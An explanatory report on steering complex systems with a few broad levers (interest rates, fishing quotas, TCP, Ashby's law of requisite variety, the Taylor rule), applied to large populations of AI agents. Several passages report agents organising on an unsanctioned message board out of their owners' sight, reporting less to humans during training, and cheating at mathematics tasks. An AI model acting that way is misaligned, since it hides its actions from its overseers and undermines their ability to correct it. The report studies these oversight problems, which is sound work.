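# Steering complex systems that nobody fully understands: coarse levers in economies, ecosystems, the internet and populations of AI agents

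## What it means to steer a system no one fully understands

People routinely steer systems that nobody can model in detail. The authorities that try to manage economies, wild fish stocks and the internet mostly use a few settings that affect the whole system. Similar settings might suit large populations of AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue goals by taking actions, often using tools and interacting with other agents.

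A central bank sets a policy rate, the interest rate that governs what commercial banks pay to borrow overnight. When the rate goes up, banks charge more for loans, households and firms borrow and spend less, and prices tend to rise more slowly. Between March 2022 and July 2023, the US Federal Reserve raised its rate from near zero to above 5%. Consumer price inflation fell from about 9% in June 2022 to about 3% a year later. A central bank knows its own rate exactly and last month's prices fairly well, but it doesn't know which firms will cancel a factory because of a rate rise, or how prices would have changed if it had left the rate alone. Supply chains were recovering over the same months, and economists still argue about how much of the fall in inflation the Fed caused.

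A fishery manager limits how many tonnes of a species boats may catch each year. Scientists estimate the stock from the catches that crews report and from nets that research vessels drag at sample points. If the estimate is 100,000 tonnes and could be off by 30% either way, a limit of 20,000 tonnes takes somewhere between 15% and 29% of the stock, and the manager cannot tell where in that range. The manager can also only guess how many young fish will survive the winter and how much catch crews threw overboard without reporting it.

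The internet has no operator. It avoids severe congestion in large part because of a rule in TCP, a protocol (a shared set of technical rules that participants follow to communicate) that carries much of its traffic. A sending computer speeds up gradually as long as it receives confirmation that its packets of data have arrived. When packets go missing, it slows down sharply, on the assumption that a link somewhere is full. Neither the computer nor the engineers who wrote the rule can tell which link is full or how many other computers share it. The engineers can change how gradually computers speed up and how sharply they slow down, but only by publishing a new standard and persuading the makers of operating systems to adopt it, which can take years.

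A *lever* is a setting that an authority can change to move a system. The *target* is the outcome the authority wants, and the *indicator* is the measurement it uses to judge whether the system is near that target. The indicator can easily diverge from the target. For example, a central bank wants money to hold its value but watches a price index, and a fishery manager who wants there to be fish in thirty years watches this year's catch.

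A *coarse lever* has few settings and acts on a whole population or its shared conditions rather than on chosen individuals. A tax code of several thousand pages reaches everybody but has too many settings to qualify. Revoking one captain's licence is simple, but it targets only one boat, so it does not qualify either.

A central bank influences mortgage lending without seeing any individual mortgage. Coarse steering of this kind differs from instructing or approving individuals, as a loan officer does when signing off each mortgage, or a person does when clicking "allow" before an AI agent sends a payment. It also differs from designing a market completely before it opens, down to who may bid, in what order and with what credentials. Designers have done this well for radio spectrum auctions, where they know the goods and roughly know the bidders, but they know less about AI agents. *An Economy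 of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) compares specifying an agent's reward to writing a contract, which can never cover every contingency. Agents do optimise something, but in the paper's words, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". Any rulebook that depends on predicting their behaviour has the same weakness. A coarse lever requires less foresight because the authority can move it again next month. The line between market design and coarse steering is blurry, since a transaction fee is one of a market's rules but is also a coarse lever if somebody can raise it while the market is running.

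### Agent populations in late 2026

An *agent population* is a set of many AI agents, often with different owners, whose interactions produce results that none of them chose. Parts of such a population already exist. Companies use agents to negotiate supplier contracts and close deals, according to the trade-press report *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (PYMNTS, 2026). AI firms are rolling out agents that shop for consumers, though some retailers, including Amazon, block them, as *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (Marketplace, 2026) reported in November. Investors are betting that the blocking won't last, and have put $515 million into startups that are building a separate internet for AI agents (*Startups Raise $515 Million to Build AI Agents Their Own Internet*, PYMNTS, 2026).

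For a week in December 2025, Anthropic ran a small marketplace called Project Deal, in which its Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees and negotiated prices without human intervention. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) uses it to show what happens when agents deal with one another on behalf of different people.

Other populations work for a single owner. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026), citing OpenAI, reports that the company recently ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics. Developers have also begun to train models for group work. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a model that learns from rewards given to the collective, and lists as a safety concern that such collectives perform better as they grow. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*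 (2026), summarised by Greenblatt (2026), reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes organised themselves through an unsanctioned message board in July 2026. This is good evidence that groups can organise out of their owners' sight.

*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) argues that no existing system yet qualifies as a society. Its definition requires large numbers of agents that have their own objectives, live under shared rules, decide for themselves, and interact over a sustained period. OpenAI's 10,000 mathematicians don't meet this definition because they all serve one goal, and the Project Deal bazaar was arguably too small. The definition is a useful guard against using the word "society" too loosely. But each of these features now exists in some system, and it is hard to see what would prevent one system from combining them all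 before long.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, uses the term *sandbox economy* for an emerging set of linked digital markets in which AI agents transact with one another. It classifies these economies by origin and permeability. The origin can be intentional, as when somebody builds a market for safe experiments, or emergent, as when a market grows up because people adopt agents. Permeability is the extent to which the sandbox and the ordinary economy affect each other. A fully sealed sandbox would be useless because its agents could never book anyone a real hotel room. In a fully permeable one that nobody planned, agents simply take part in the existing economy, and Tomašev and colleagues expect something close to this unless people change course.

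The permeability results from many separate choices about what agents may connect to. No single company or government sets it, so changing it is a collective action problem. According to the paper, human oversight in real time will often be impossible because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, and perhaps no one can see the state of the whole system because the agents belong to many owners.

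In December 2025 much the same group extended the idea in *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to perform any task that humans routinely perform, may first appear as a network of agents that each fall well short of general ability but reach it together. They illustrate this *patchwork hypothesis* with a financial report. A coordinating agent asks a second agent to search for market news and company filings. A third extracts the revenue and income figures from the filings, a fourth runs code to analyse the trend, and the coordinator writes the report. None of the four could have produced it alone. If such a network covered enough kinds of work, it could become generally capable without a clear moment when this happened, because standard capability tests are run on one system at a time.

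The hypothesis was based partly on how uneven single models were in 2025, and single models have improved a great deal since, so the patchwork may not come first. The argument about steering still applies, though. The paper describes the task as closer to governing a system than to aligning one agent, and adds that fully general agents may need the same governance if they are free to interact.

### Why inspecting agents one by one falls short

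Suppose a reviewer needs ten minutes to check one agent's record. Checking 10,000 agents would take about 1,670 hours, most of a working year for one person, which a large company could easily afford. But problems may arise from what two agents do together, and 10,000 agents form nearly 50 million pairs. At ten minutes a pair, checking them all would take more than 4,000 people a year. The actual cost would be far lower, because most pairs never meet and automated reviewers are cheap. Still, where agents mix freely, the number of possible encounters grows much faster than the number of agents.

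Extra staff cannot remove every limit on predicting what an agent will do. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that no algorithm can decide, for every agent able to run arbitrary programs, whether it will run a dangerous one. The proof centers on an agent that first runs a harmless program and then, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent is dangerous requires predicting whether the first program finishes. That is the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed in 1936 to have no general solution. Real agents have limited memory and time, so the question is decidable in principle, but it remains intractable in general.

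These results concern the worst case, so it may still be possible to check a particular agent well enough for ordinary purposes. The same paper also shows that agents that are provably safe alone can be unsafe together, which is a harder problem for inspectors. Suppose one agent will write any program on request but cannot run it, and another will run any program it receives but cannot write one. Each would pass inspection by itself, but together they could write and run a harmful program.

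A population can also go wrong because of what its environment rewards. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, imagine a hundred fishing boats leaving harbour when a radio call reports whales ahead. Ninety turn back and catch nothing, while ten carry on and return with a catch. An inspector who interviewed the captains that morning would have passed ninety of them but learned little about next season, when the captains will expect turning back to bankrupt them.

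Baronchelli similarly notes that when two agents bargain, the owner on each side authorises the deal, but nobody authorises the going prices and standard terms that emerge from thousands of deals. In experiments by Baronchelli and co-workers, a group could even settle on a bias that no member showed alone.

Testing the agents as a group is better than testing them individually. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends putting all the agents together in a controlled setting, configured as they will be in use, and letting them interact over many rounds, because group failures take time to build up and a question-and-answer test will generally miss them. But the test population will usually be smaller than the real one, and in Crawley and Tanaka's mathematical model, a small group of cooperating agents can be harmless while a larger group of the same agents is not.

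### Control as setting and reaching goals

If nobody can check or direct every agent in a population, it is unclear what controlling the population would mean. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that most writing on loss of control never defines control. They define it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not certain to happen anyway, and to reach them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it comes whatever anyone does. Someone who wins the lottery without cheating isn't in control of winning either, because they couldn't do it reliably.

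Chin and colleagues give four requirements for steering a system. First, whoever is in control must be able to set goals and change them when circumstances or wishes change. Second, there must be a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, then sensing again to see what the action did. Third, the loop must have requisite variety, meaning enough different responses for the disturbances it will meet. A thermostat that reads the temperature once a year fails this requirement, even if the boiler is good. Fourth, if parts of the system have their own goals, those goals must be sufficiently aligned with the goals of the whole. This alignment can be far from complete. A delivery company needs its drivers to want the parcels to arrive on time, but it can ignore the fact that a driver would rather be doing something else.

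Early evidence from agent groups suggests that sensing is a weak spot. In some runs of Project Deal, Anthropic randomly assigned people either a stronger or a weaker model. The same broken folding bike sold for $65 with the stronger agent and $38 with the weaker one. Yet Baronchelli reports that, in a survey afterwards, people with the weaker agent rated their bargains about as fair as everyone else did. They could not see what a better agent would have got. In *Avalon-M1*'s tests, no agent joined a cyberattack or took control from humans, but reporting to humans declined persistently during training in two of three oversight scenarios. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a team of mathematics agents at DeepMind in which cheating and then whistleblowing arose without outside intervention. Those agents had a private channel for reporting bugs and grievances, but nobody was actively monitoring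 it.

From here on, this report uses the four requirements to test for *human direction*, which is people's continuing ability to choose where a system should head, move it that way, see whether it moved, and change their minds. This test is stricter than asking whether a lever works. If a fee cuts spam among agents by 90%, the lever has worked. But human direction has still shrunk if people can no longer tell what else the fee did, or can't lower it again because too many businesses now depend on it.

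Some social theorists would not call any of this "control". Chin and colleagues discuss Watson and Brezovec, who hold that outsiders can only perturb a social system, never command it, and recommend observing how it operates and shaping its conditions. Chin and colleagues answer that this is very close to what they mean by control. The dispute looks largely verbal, but it leaves open the empirical question of whether shaping conditions reliably achieves the chosen goal or only disturbs the system. The answer may well differ from lever to lever.

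Steering a system is different from controlling each agent in it. In an example from Chin and colleagues, a shepherd with a dog controls the flock without controlling every sheep at every moment. Similarly, the Federal Reserve slows borrowing by people who have never heard of the policy rate. Conversely, every agent in a market could do exactly what its owner asked while the market as a whole drifted to prices that no owner wanted. Tight control of individuals can even make the system harder to steer, because rules that restrict individuals usually also limit how they can respond to unexpected events.

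A stray agent can do much more harm than a stray sheep, though. The shepherd loses one sheep, but an agent with a password it shouldn't have could shut down a hospital's computers, even if the other 9,999 agents behave well on average. A coarse lever offers little protection against that sort of harm, so the work of making individual agents safe has to continue alongside it, as Bariach and Law also insist.

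## How much a few settings can control

A lever with few settings can counteract only a limited range of disturbances, and simple counting gives the limit. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), proved this limit in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) and called it the law of requisite variety. Chin and colleagues took their requirement of enough different responses from this law. *Variety* is the number of distinct states something can be in. A *regulator* is anything whose job is to keep an outcome acceptable despite disturbances, such as a thermostat, a pilot or a central bank.

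### Nine disturbances and three responses

Ashby's proof is a game with a table. A player called the disturbance picks a column, numbered 1 to 9. The regulator sees the column and picks a row, and the letter where the two meet is the outcome. This is one of his tables, turned on its side:

| Response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | f | k | m | b | c | h | j | a | l |
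| β | f | e | k | b | q | h | d | p | n |
| γ | k | f | a | b | c | m | d | j | h |

No letter appears twice in the same row, so no response gives the same outcome for two disturbances. Suppose the goal is *k* every time. The regulator can answer disturbance 1 with γ, 2 with α and 3 with β. It has then used the only *k* in each row, so the fourth disturbance must produce a different outcome. Each outcome can occur for at most three disturbances, so nine disturbances leave at least 9/3 = 3 different outcomes whatever the regulator does. In general, *r* disturbances and *c* responses leave at least *r*/*c* outcomes.

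That figure is a minimum, and a regulator may not be able to reach it. In this table, the fewest outcomes the regulator can achieve is five. Disturbance 4 always produces *b*, disturbance 5 produces only *c* or *q*, and none of those letters appears in any other column. The other seven columns need three more letters, such as *k*, *h* and *j*.

With variety measured in logarithms, the division becomes a subtraction:

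V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

Nine disturbances amount to about 3.2 bits and three responses to about 1.6, which leaves about 1.6 bits, or three outcomes again. Ashby also proved a version for entropy, the standard measure of unpredictability. In that version, a regulator's variety helps only to the extent that its responses track the disturbance, so responding at random does not help.

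The entropy version ties the law to a theorem of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Shannon had shown that a correction channel can remove only as much noise from a message as the channel can carry. Ashby treated disturbances as the noise and the regulator as the channel. In one of his exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers report to him, each sending 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at two bits a letter. Together they can send 576,000 bits a day, less than 6% of the 10 million needed. Even if the general had complete information, he could dictate only 360,000 bits of orders a day.

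The same calculation gives a small number for a central bank. Suppose the Federal Reserve meets eight times a year and each time chooses among nine options for its interest rate, from a one-point cut to a one-point increase in quarter-point steps. Its choices amount to about 25 bits a year. If each firm in the country either suffers some misfortune that year or doesn't, 25 bits are enough to respond separately to only about 25 firms.

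Two years after the book, in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (1958, reprinted in 1991), Ashby argued that complex systems are difficult because their parts differ and interact richly, producing more information than an observer can take in.

The law's minimum number of outcomes falls, however, if a single response gives the same outcome for several disturbances. If each letter appeared three times in every row, nine disturbances and three responses could in principle leave a single outcome. Ashby's example of such *buffering* is a tortoise's shell, which reduces many kinds of bites and blows to almost nothing without the tortoise doing anything. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, Heylighen and Joslyn point out that a popular version of the law, which says a regulator needs at least as much variety as the disturbances,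 ignores buffering and is false in general. They cite a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movements, yet finds food and avoids poison in a complicated environment. It presumably succeeds because good spots are common enough to find by moving at random.

### Whether a regulator must be a model

A limit on responses doesn't determine how much the regulator has to understand. The title of Conant and Ashby (1970), *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, seemed to answer that question. If it were true in the ordinary sense of "model", coarse steering of systems that nobody can model would be hopeless.

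Their theorem is much narrower. The system's state and the regulator's response together determine the outcome. Conant and Ashby call regulation successful when the outcome's entropy is as low as possible. They prove that the simplest regulator to achieve this always gives the same response to the same state, which makes its response a function of the system's state.

*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) illustrates the theorem's short proof with three equally likely states. In two of them the regulator always gets outcome A. In the third it chooses at random, with equal odds, between a response that gives A and one that gives B. Outcome A then occurs five times in six, and the entropy is 0.65 bits. If the regulator always chooses the response that gives A, the entropy falls to zero. The same change improves any regulator that lets one state lead to different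 outcomes. When two responses lead to the same outcome, choosing between them at random adds needless complexity, so the simplest regulator always uses the same one.

Calling this function a model is a stretch, because it can be constant. A regulator that gives the same response whatever happens can satisfy the theorem. A thermostat that reliably holds a living room at 350°F can also satisfy it, because the theorem only requires low entropy, which makes the outcome predictable but not necessarily pleasant. Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators are not models, and describe those as unnecessarily complex, which contradicts the "every" in their title. The proof also assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the system's state. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) describes the theorem's premises as highly unlikely to hold in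 real settings.

*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) gives conditions under which a regulator must hold a model. The regulator must decide optimally, and some information must arrive early, so that it has to be stored. Storage must be scarce enough that the regulator keeps as little as possible. The regulator must also face so many possible problems, depending on later information, that any difference in what the early information implied about the system could matter. Under these conditions, what the regulator stores must be equivalent to a full set of probabilities for the system's state. A later post, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, extends the original theorem to noisy outcomes.

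Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. But the beliefs may be trivial, and they belong to the observer's interpretation as much as to the regulator. *Requisite Complexity*, Crutchfield's commentary on the 1970 paper, draws on later mathematical work showing that chaos and self-organisation make complex systems inherently hard to predict or design. So even a regulator that needs a detailed model may not be able to get one.

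This is fairly good news for coarse levers. A central bank that adjusts one interest rate to keep one price index rising about 2% a year doesn't meet Wentworth's conditions, so a rough rule may serve it well. An agency that must be ready for any emergency in a population of AI agents comes much closer to meeting them.

### The argument that people have too little variety

Several writers have turned Ashby's law into an argument that people cannot control large numbers of AI agents. Spelled out, it has five premises:

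1. Keeping outcomes within bounds takes enough different responses, or enough buffering, for the disturbances.
2. The variety of an agent population grows combinatorially with the number of agents, their tools and their freedom to act.
3. The number of different responses people can make in a given time is roughly fixed.
4. To direct the population, people must hold most of its variety in check.
5. Nothing else will hold it in check for them.

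It follows that people cannot direct a large enough population of agents. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for supervising AI agents in companies, draws nearly this conclusion: "unaided human oversight fails mathematically, not managerially". *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) states the strong form of the law, that complete control requires at least as much variety as the environment has. It adds that a regulator whose information channel is too slow will fail however good its policy is. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) raises a similar concern without the mathematics, and adds that people may be unable to undo some of what agents do.

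The law itself is indisputable because it is a fact about tables. The claim about combinatorial growth is true of possible states. If 10,000 agents each face one yes-or-no choice, their choices can combine in 2 to the power of 10,000 ways, which is 10,000 bits of variety. But Ashby warned that first estimates of variety are too high when the disturbances depend on one another. He wrote that discovering such a constraint is the "only hope" for a regulator of fixed capacity.

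Human variety depends on what people have to help them. *The CASE Framework* proposes multiplying it with supervision tools while reducing the variety of the agents. Using such tools is sensible, but they will often be AI agents too, which somebody will also have to supervise. The framework also relies on Conant and Ashby for the claim that an oversight system must contain a model of its agents, but their theorem doesn't establish this.

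The last two premises bear most of the weight, and they are the ones that coarse steering puts in doubt.

### Steering a few totals

People steering a system may not care about most of its variety. Suppose 10,000 agents decide each hour whether to buy computing power now or wait, and the market's operator cares only about the share that buy. Rounded to the nearest percentage point, that share has 101 possible values and takes about 6.7 bits to specify, while the full list of who bought takes 10,000 bits. If each surge in demand produces a different share at any given fee, a fee with 21 levels could at best limit the share to five possible values.

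This works only for harms that show up in the total. The share can hold steady at 50% while the same 100 agents are shut out of the market every hour. The saving also shrinks as people care about more totals. Jan Tinbergen, a Dutch economist, gave the rule for this in 1952. To hit several independent targets exactly, an authority needs at least as many independent instruments (here called levers).

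Say the operator of an agent marketplace wants to cut traffic from 100,000 messages an hour to 70,000 and keep completed deals at 10,000. Each cent of fee per message removes 10,000 messages and 500 deals. A three-cent fee hits the traffic target but leaves only 8,500 deals, and no other fee hits both targets. Now add a bonus for completed deals, each cent of which brings 300 more deals and 2,000 more messages. With a fee of *f* cents and a bonus of *b* cents, the operator needs

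−10,000*f* + 2,000*b* = −30,000 messages

−500*f* + 300*b* = 0 deals

The solution is a fee of 4.5 cents and a bonus of 7.5 cents. The fee has to be higher than before because the bonus adds traffic.

Tinbergen's rule requires the levers to be independent. Suppose the operator had instead added a charge per kilobyte, and all messages were about the same length. The charge would remove messages and deals in the same 20 to 1 ratio as the fee, so the two would act as a single lever. The rule also assumes that the authority knows all four effects, that they stay the same, and that it can move each lever as far as the calculation requires. Ashby's law concerns the number of settings rather than the number of levers, and an authority needs enough of both.

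### Parts that regulate themselves

A householder sets a thermostat once and leaves it to respond to each gust of wind. Ashby showed formally that if a regulator can cancel every disturbance, a separate controller has complete control just by telling it which outcome to aim for. Choosing among three targets takes the controller 1.6 bits, however many disturbances the regulator handles. *The CASE Framework* borrows this structure for companies, with each team fully overseeing its own agents within limits that the company sets.

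Self-regulation explains how large states and firms function at all. Ashby estimated Hitler's power to regulate Germany at "just 1 man-power", though he added that only the future could test the claim. If he was right, other people did the rest of the regulating, and their work served Hitler only as far as their aims matched his.

When the aims of a system's parts don't match those of whoever is steering it, self-regulation works against the lever. For example, suppose shopping agents have owners who want 40 quotes for every purchase. The operator charges a fee per message to reduce the load on its computers, so each agent packs its 40 requests into one long message. The agents still get 40 quotes, and the load hardly changes. The roles in Ashby's table are now swapped. The fee is the disturbance, and the agent is a good regulator because it keeps the number of quotes at its owner's target.

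### Detail that averages out

Leaving the detail unregulated may not matter, and in 1961 Herbert Simon and Albert Ando worked out one set of conditions under which it doesn't. They called a system *nearly decomposable* if it divides into groups whose members affect one another strongly but affect other groups only weakly. Each group settles internally long before the groups settle with one another. From then on, the members of a group keep nearly fixed proportions, so one total can stand for the whole group. Ashby had noticed a similar structure in nature. The animals in a herd of cattle, for example, affect one another much less than the parts of a single animal affect one another.

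Suppose, for example, that a temperature difference between two corners of a room in a building halves every five minutes, while a difference between two rooms halves every ten hours. After an hour, 1/4,096 of the difference between the corners remains, compared with 93% of the difference between the rooms. A building manager who checks every hour therefore needs only one reading per room. If somebody props the doors open, so that differences between rooms also halve every five minutes, it no longer makes sense to treat the rooms as separate units. Similarly, if AI agents from different companies bargain with one another at machine speed, it could stop making sense to treat the companies as separate units.

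Chance differences between agents can also cancel out, provided that the agents act independently. If 10,000 agents each buy with probability one half, about 5,000 will buy, with a standard deviation of 50, or half a percentage point of the population. Now suppose the correlation between any two agents is 0.01, perhaps because they run on the same model. That correlation would be nearly invisible in any single pair, but it raises the standard deviation of the total tenfold, to about 500. Adding more agents barely helps, because the standard deviation never falls below about five percentage points of the population.

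Agents that communicate can coordinate far more closely than that, as OpenAI's agents did when they organised themselves through a message board in July 2026. What looked like 10,000 small disturbances then becomes one large one, possibly of a kind the lever has never been used to control.

Agents that act against the regulator are even harder to handle, because they can choose which disturbances occur. Suppose a set of levers copes with 95 out of 100 equally common disturbances. It fails one time in twenty if the disturbances are random, but an opponent that discovers the other five can make it fail every time. The average failure rate is therefore a poor guide to how the levers will perform against an opponent. Ashby compared this case to a predator and its prey, where each attack responds to the last defence, and referred his readers to game theory.

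### Steering a crowd by its density

Engineers who work on robot swarms have gone furthest in turning control of totals into a working method. Di Bernardo (2026), in *Multi-Scale Control of Large Agent Populations*, reviews the work of his group in Naples. They control a population's *density*, meaning how many agents are in each place, without planning each agent's route. The density ρ follows an equation of this form, where the subscripts *t* and *x* mean rates of change over time and along a line:

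ρ_t + [ρ(f∗ρ + U)]_x = 0

The density at a point changes only as agents flow in or out. Their speed is the push they give one another, f∗ρ, plus a control U that the engineer chooses. The controller measures the density, compares it with the desired density and calculates U for every position. Each agent then receives the value for its position. The difficulty of the calculation doesn't depend on the number of agents.

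Treating a crowd as a fluid in this way is an approximation that becomes more accurate as the crowd grows. *Target-density formation in swarms with stochastic sensing and dynamics* (2025) derives a similar averaged equation and compares it with simulations of 10,000 to a million agents.

A controller can steer a population without reaching every agent. In *shepherding*, a few herders steer a larger number of agents that nobody controls directly. Di Bernardo reports that the number of herders needed grows more slowly than the population, as the population size raised to some power below one. If that power were one half, a population 100 times larger would need only ten times as many herders. But herding works less well when the density of agents falls below a critical level.

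The method needs an accurate measurement of the density, a way to turn the calculated control into something the agents act on, and a reasonable description of how the agents influence one another. The basic version also assumes the agents are all alike. Di Bernardo and his co-workers can allow for differences in speed, sensing range and strength of interaction, but the error grows as the agents differ more. Stronger control reduces the error but takes more effort. The experiments so far are small. In the largest, a few physical robots and many virtual ones, up to 100 in all, reliably formed the required patterns.

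AI agents fit these assumptions poorly. An operator could treat an agent's "place" as the task it is doing or the price it is asking, and a fee that varies with the price could serve as U. But nobody has a trustworthy equation for how such agents influence one another, and they make discrete choices, such as accepting or refusing an offer. Di Bernardo lists models for agents of that kind among the open problems, along with the errors caused by using a finite number of agents to approximate a smooth density. AI agents may also learn to predict the controller, which his robots don't do. In one version of the method, every robot estimates the density from information exchanged with its neighbours. A robot gains nothing by misreporting its position, but a trading agent whose "place" is the lowest price it will accept would usually gain by misreporting that price.

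## How hard to push when the effect is uncertain and late

An engineer who steers a swarm of robots sees their response within seconds. A central bank that changes its interest rate waits a year or more for most of the effect, and even then can't cleanly separate that effect from everything else that happened in the meantime. Both the delay and the uncertainty affect how far it should move the rate.

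### From the policy rate to prices

The policy rate applies directly only to very short loans. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, describes how it reaches everyone else. Traders combine the current rate with their guesses about what the central bank will do later, and their trading sets the interest on loans of ten or thirty years. The policy rate also changes the extra return that investors demand for holding risky assets. These changes affect how much households and firms spend. When firms sell less and find workers more easily, they raise prices and wages more slowly. The slope of the *Phillips curve*, the relation between unemployment and inflation, determines how much extra unemployment it takes to lower inflation by one percentage point.

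Traders can push up long-term interest rates before a central bank has raised its own rate much. The average US thirty-year mortgage rate rose from about 3% at the end of 2021 to 5% in April 2022, when the Federal Reserve had raised its own rate by only a quarter of a point.

Spending and prices respond more slowly. The Bank of England's rate-setting committee estimated in 1999 that a rate change has its largest effect on output after about a year and on inflation after about two. The bank also needs time to notice a problem and decide what to do. The economist Milton Friedman argued in a 1961 passage, reproduced by the American economics institute AIER, that giving officials discretion lengthens this delay, because inertia and politics make them slow to reverse a mistake.

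Friedman's own estimates of the lag were long and varied widely. The blog post *The three lags on monetary policy* reports that, over 18 business cycles, growth in the money stock peaked on average 16 months before business did, but the lead ranged from 6 to 29 months. These figures probably overstate the lag, because they compare a rate of growth with a level. If money and business rose and fell exactly together over a four-year cycle, the growth of money would still peak 12 months before business did, but this effect doesn't as easily explain why the lead varied so much.

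### The Taylor rule

Taylor (1993), in *Discretion versus policy rules in practice*, gave a formula for setting the US policy rate:

r = p + 0.5y + 0.5(p − 2) + 2

*r* is the policy rate, *p* is inflation over the past year and *y* is the *output gap*, the percentage by which the economy's output exceeds its trend. With inflation at 2% and output on trend, the formula gives a rate of 4%. If inflation rises to 3%, the formula gives 5.5%, so the rate rises 1.5 times as much as inflation.

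The important feature is that the rate rises by more than inflation does, a condition now known as the *Taylor principle*. The real cost of borrowing is roughly the interest rate minus inflation, since inflation shrinks the value of the debt. If inflation rises by one percentage point and the bank raises its rate by only 0.8, borrowing still becomes 0.2 points cheaper in real terms, so people borrow and spend more, and inflation rises further.

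Taylor chose the two 0.5s because they were round numbers, and was surprised by how well the formula matched what the Fed had done from 1987 to 1992. The main exception was 1987, when the Fed cut rates after a stock market crash. He didn't want anyone to follow the formula mechanically. He wrote that a quarter is too short to average out a temporary jump in commodity prices, but too long to hold the rate still when a recession is starting.

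Taylor drew on a comparison of nine economic models. The models implied different sizes for the coefficients, but rules that responded to prices and output did better than rules that responded to the exchange rate or the money supply. For an authority that doesn't know which model is right, a result shared across models is more useful than the best answer from any single model. Cochrane, Taylor and Wieland also judge simple rules by whether they perform well across models.

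### Brainard's case for a smaller push

Taylor's coefficients don't depend on how sure the bank is about the effect of its interest rate. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, showed that the strength of a policy response should take this uncertainty into account.

Suppose inflation is 2 points too high. A push of size *u* lowers it by *bu*, where *b* is uncertain, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The bank wants the smallest expected squared miss, which is

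E[(2 − bu)²] = (2 − u)² + 0.25u²

Suppose the gap is 2 and each unit of push closes 1 unit of it on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The expected squared miss after a push of *u* is then (2 − *u*)² + 0.25*u*². The first term is the squared miss if the push works as expected. The second is the variance the push creates, which grows with the square of the push. Setting the derivative to zero gives −2(2 − *u*) + 0.5*u* = 0, so *u* = 2/1.25 = 1.6. A push of 2 would close the gap on average, but its expected squared miss is 1, compared with 0.8 for a push of 1.6 and 4 for doing nothing. For a gap *G* and an effect per unit of push with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the best push is *Gm*/(*m*² + *s*²).

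Only uncertainty about the lever's effect has this result. An unpredictable oil shock adds the same amount to the expected loss whatever the bank does, so it doesn't change how hard the bank should push.

The bank in the example expects to be left with a gap of 0.4. If the effect varies independently from one period to the next, the bank should push again by 80% of whatever remains, and on average the gap shrinks to a fifth of its size each time. *Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model* shows more generally that gradual adjustment is best under this kind of uncertainty. Such caution keeps inflation off target for longer. *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (2026) argues that a central bank that doesn't know the slope of the Phillips curve has a reason to tolerate larger misses.

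*Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics* (Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf, 2026) applied the cautious formula to US forecasts of inflation and unemployment made on 90 dates between 1980 and 2022. The formula cut each recommended rate change to about 71% of what the uncorrected estimates implied. The paper then tested both policies on 10,000 artificial histories in which the true effect was known. Typical losses were almost the same, and the cautious policy did better only about half the time. Its advantage came from the rare histories in which the estimated effect was close to zero, because dividing by such a small number produces an enormous push. Averaged over all the histories, the benefit of caution equaled that of avoiding an inflation or unemployment gap of 0.47 points lasting five years.

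### When uncertainty calls for a harder push

In Brainard's example the uncertain number multiplies the push. If it multiplies the gap that the bank leaves behind, the conclusion reverses.

Suppose again that inflation is 2 points too high, and that a push of *u* reliably lowers it by *u* but reduces output by *u*². The remaining gap of 2 − *u* carries over into the next year, multiplied by some factor. If that factor is known to be 1, the bank minimises *u*² + (2 − *u*)², and the best push is 1. If the factor instead has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, its average square is 1.25, so the bank minimises *u*² + 1.25(2 − *u*)². The best push rises to 1.11, because a smaller gap leaves less for the uncertain factor to multiply.

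Söderström (2002), in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters*, found in a fuller model of an economy that uncertainty about how long inflation persists could justify a stronger response, while uncertainty about the other parameters justified a weaker one. The idea about persistence goes back to Roger Craine in 1979, according to *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation* (2023), which lists several later confirmations. The bank therefore has to identify what it is uncertain about before deciding how cautious to be.

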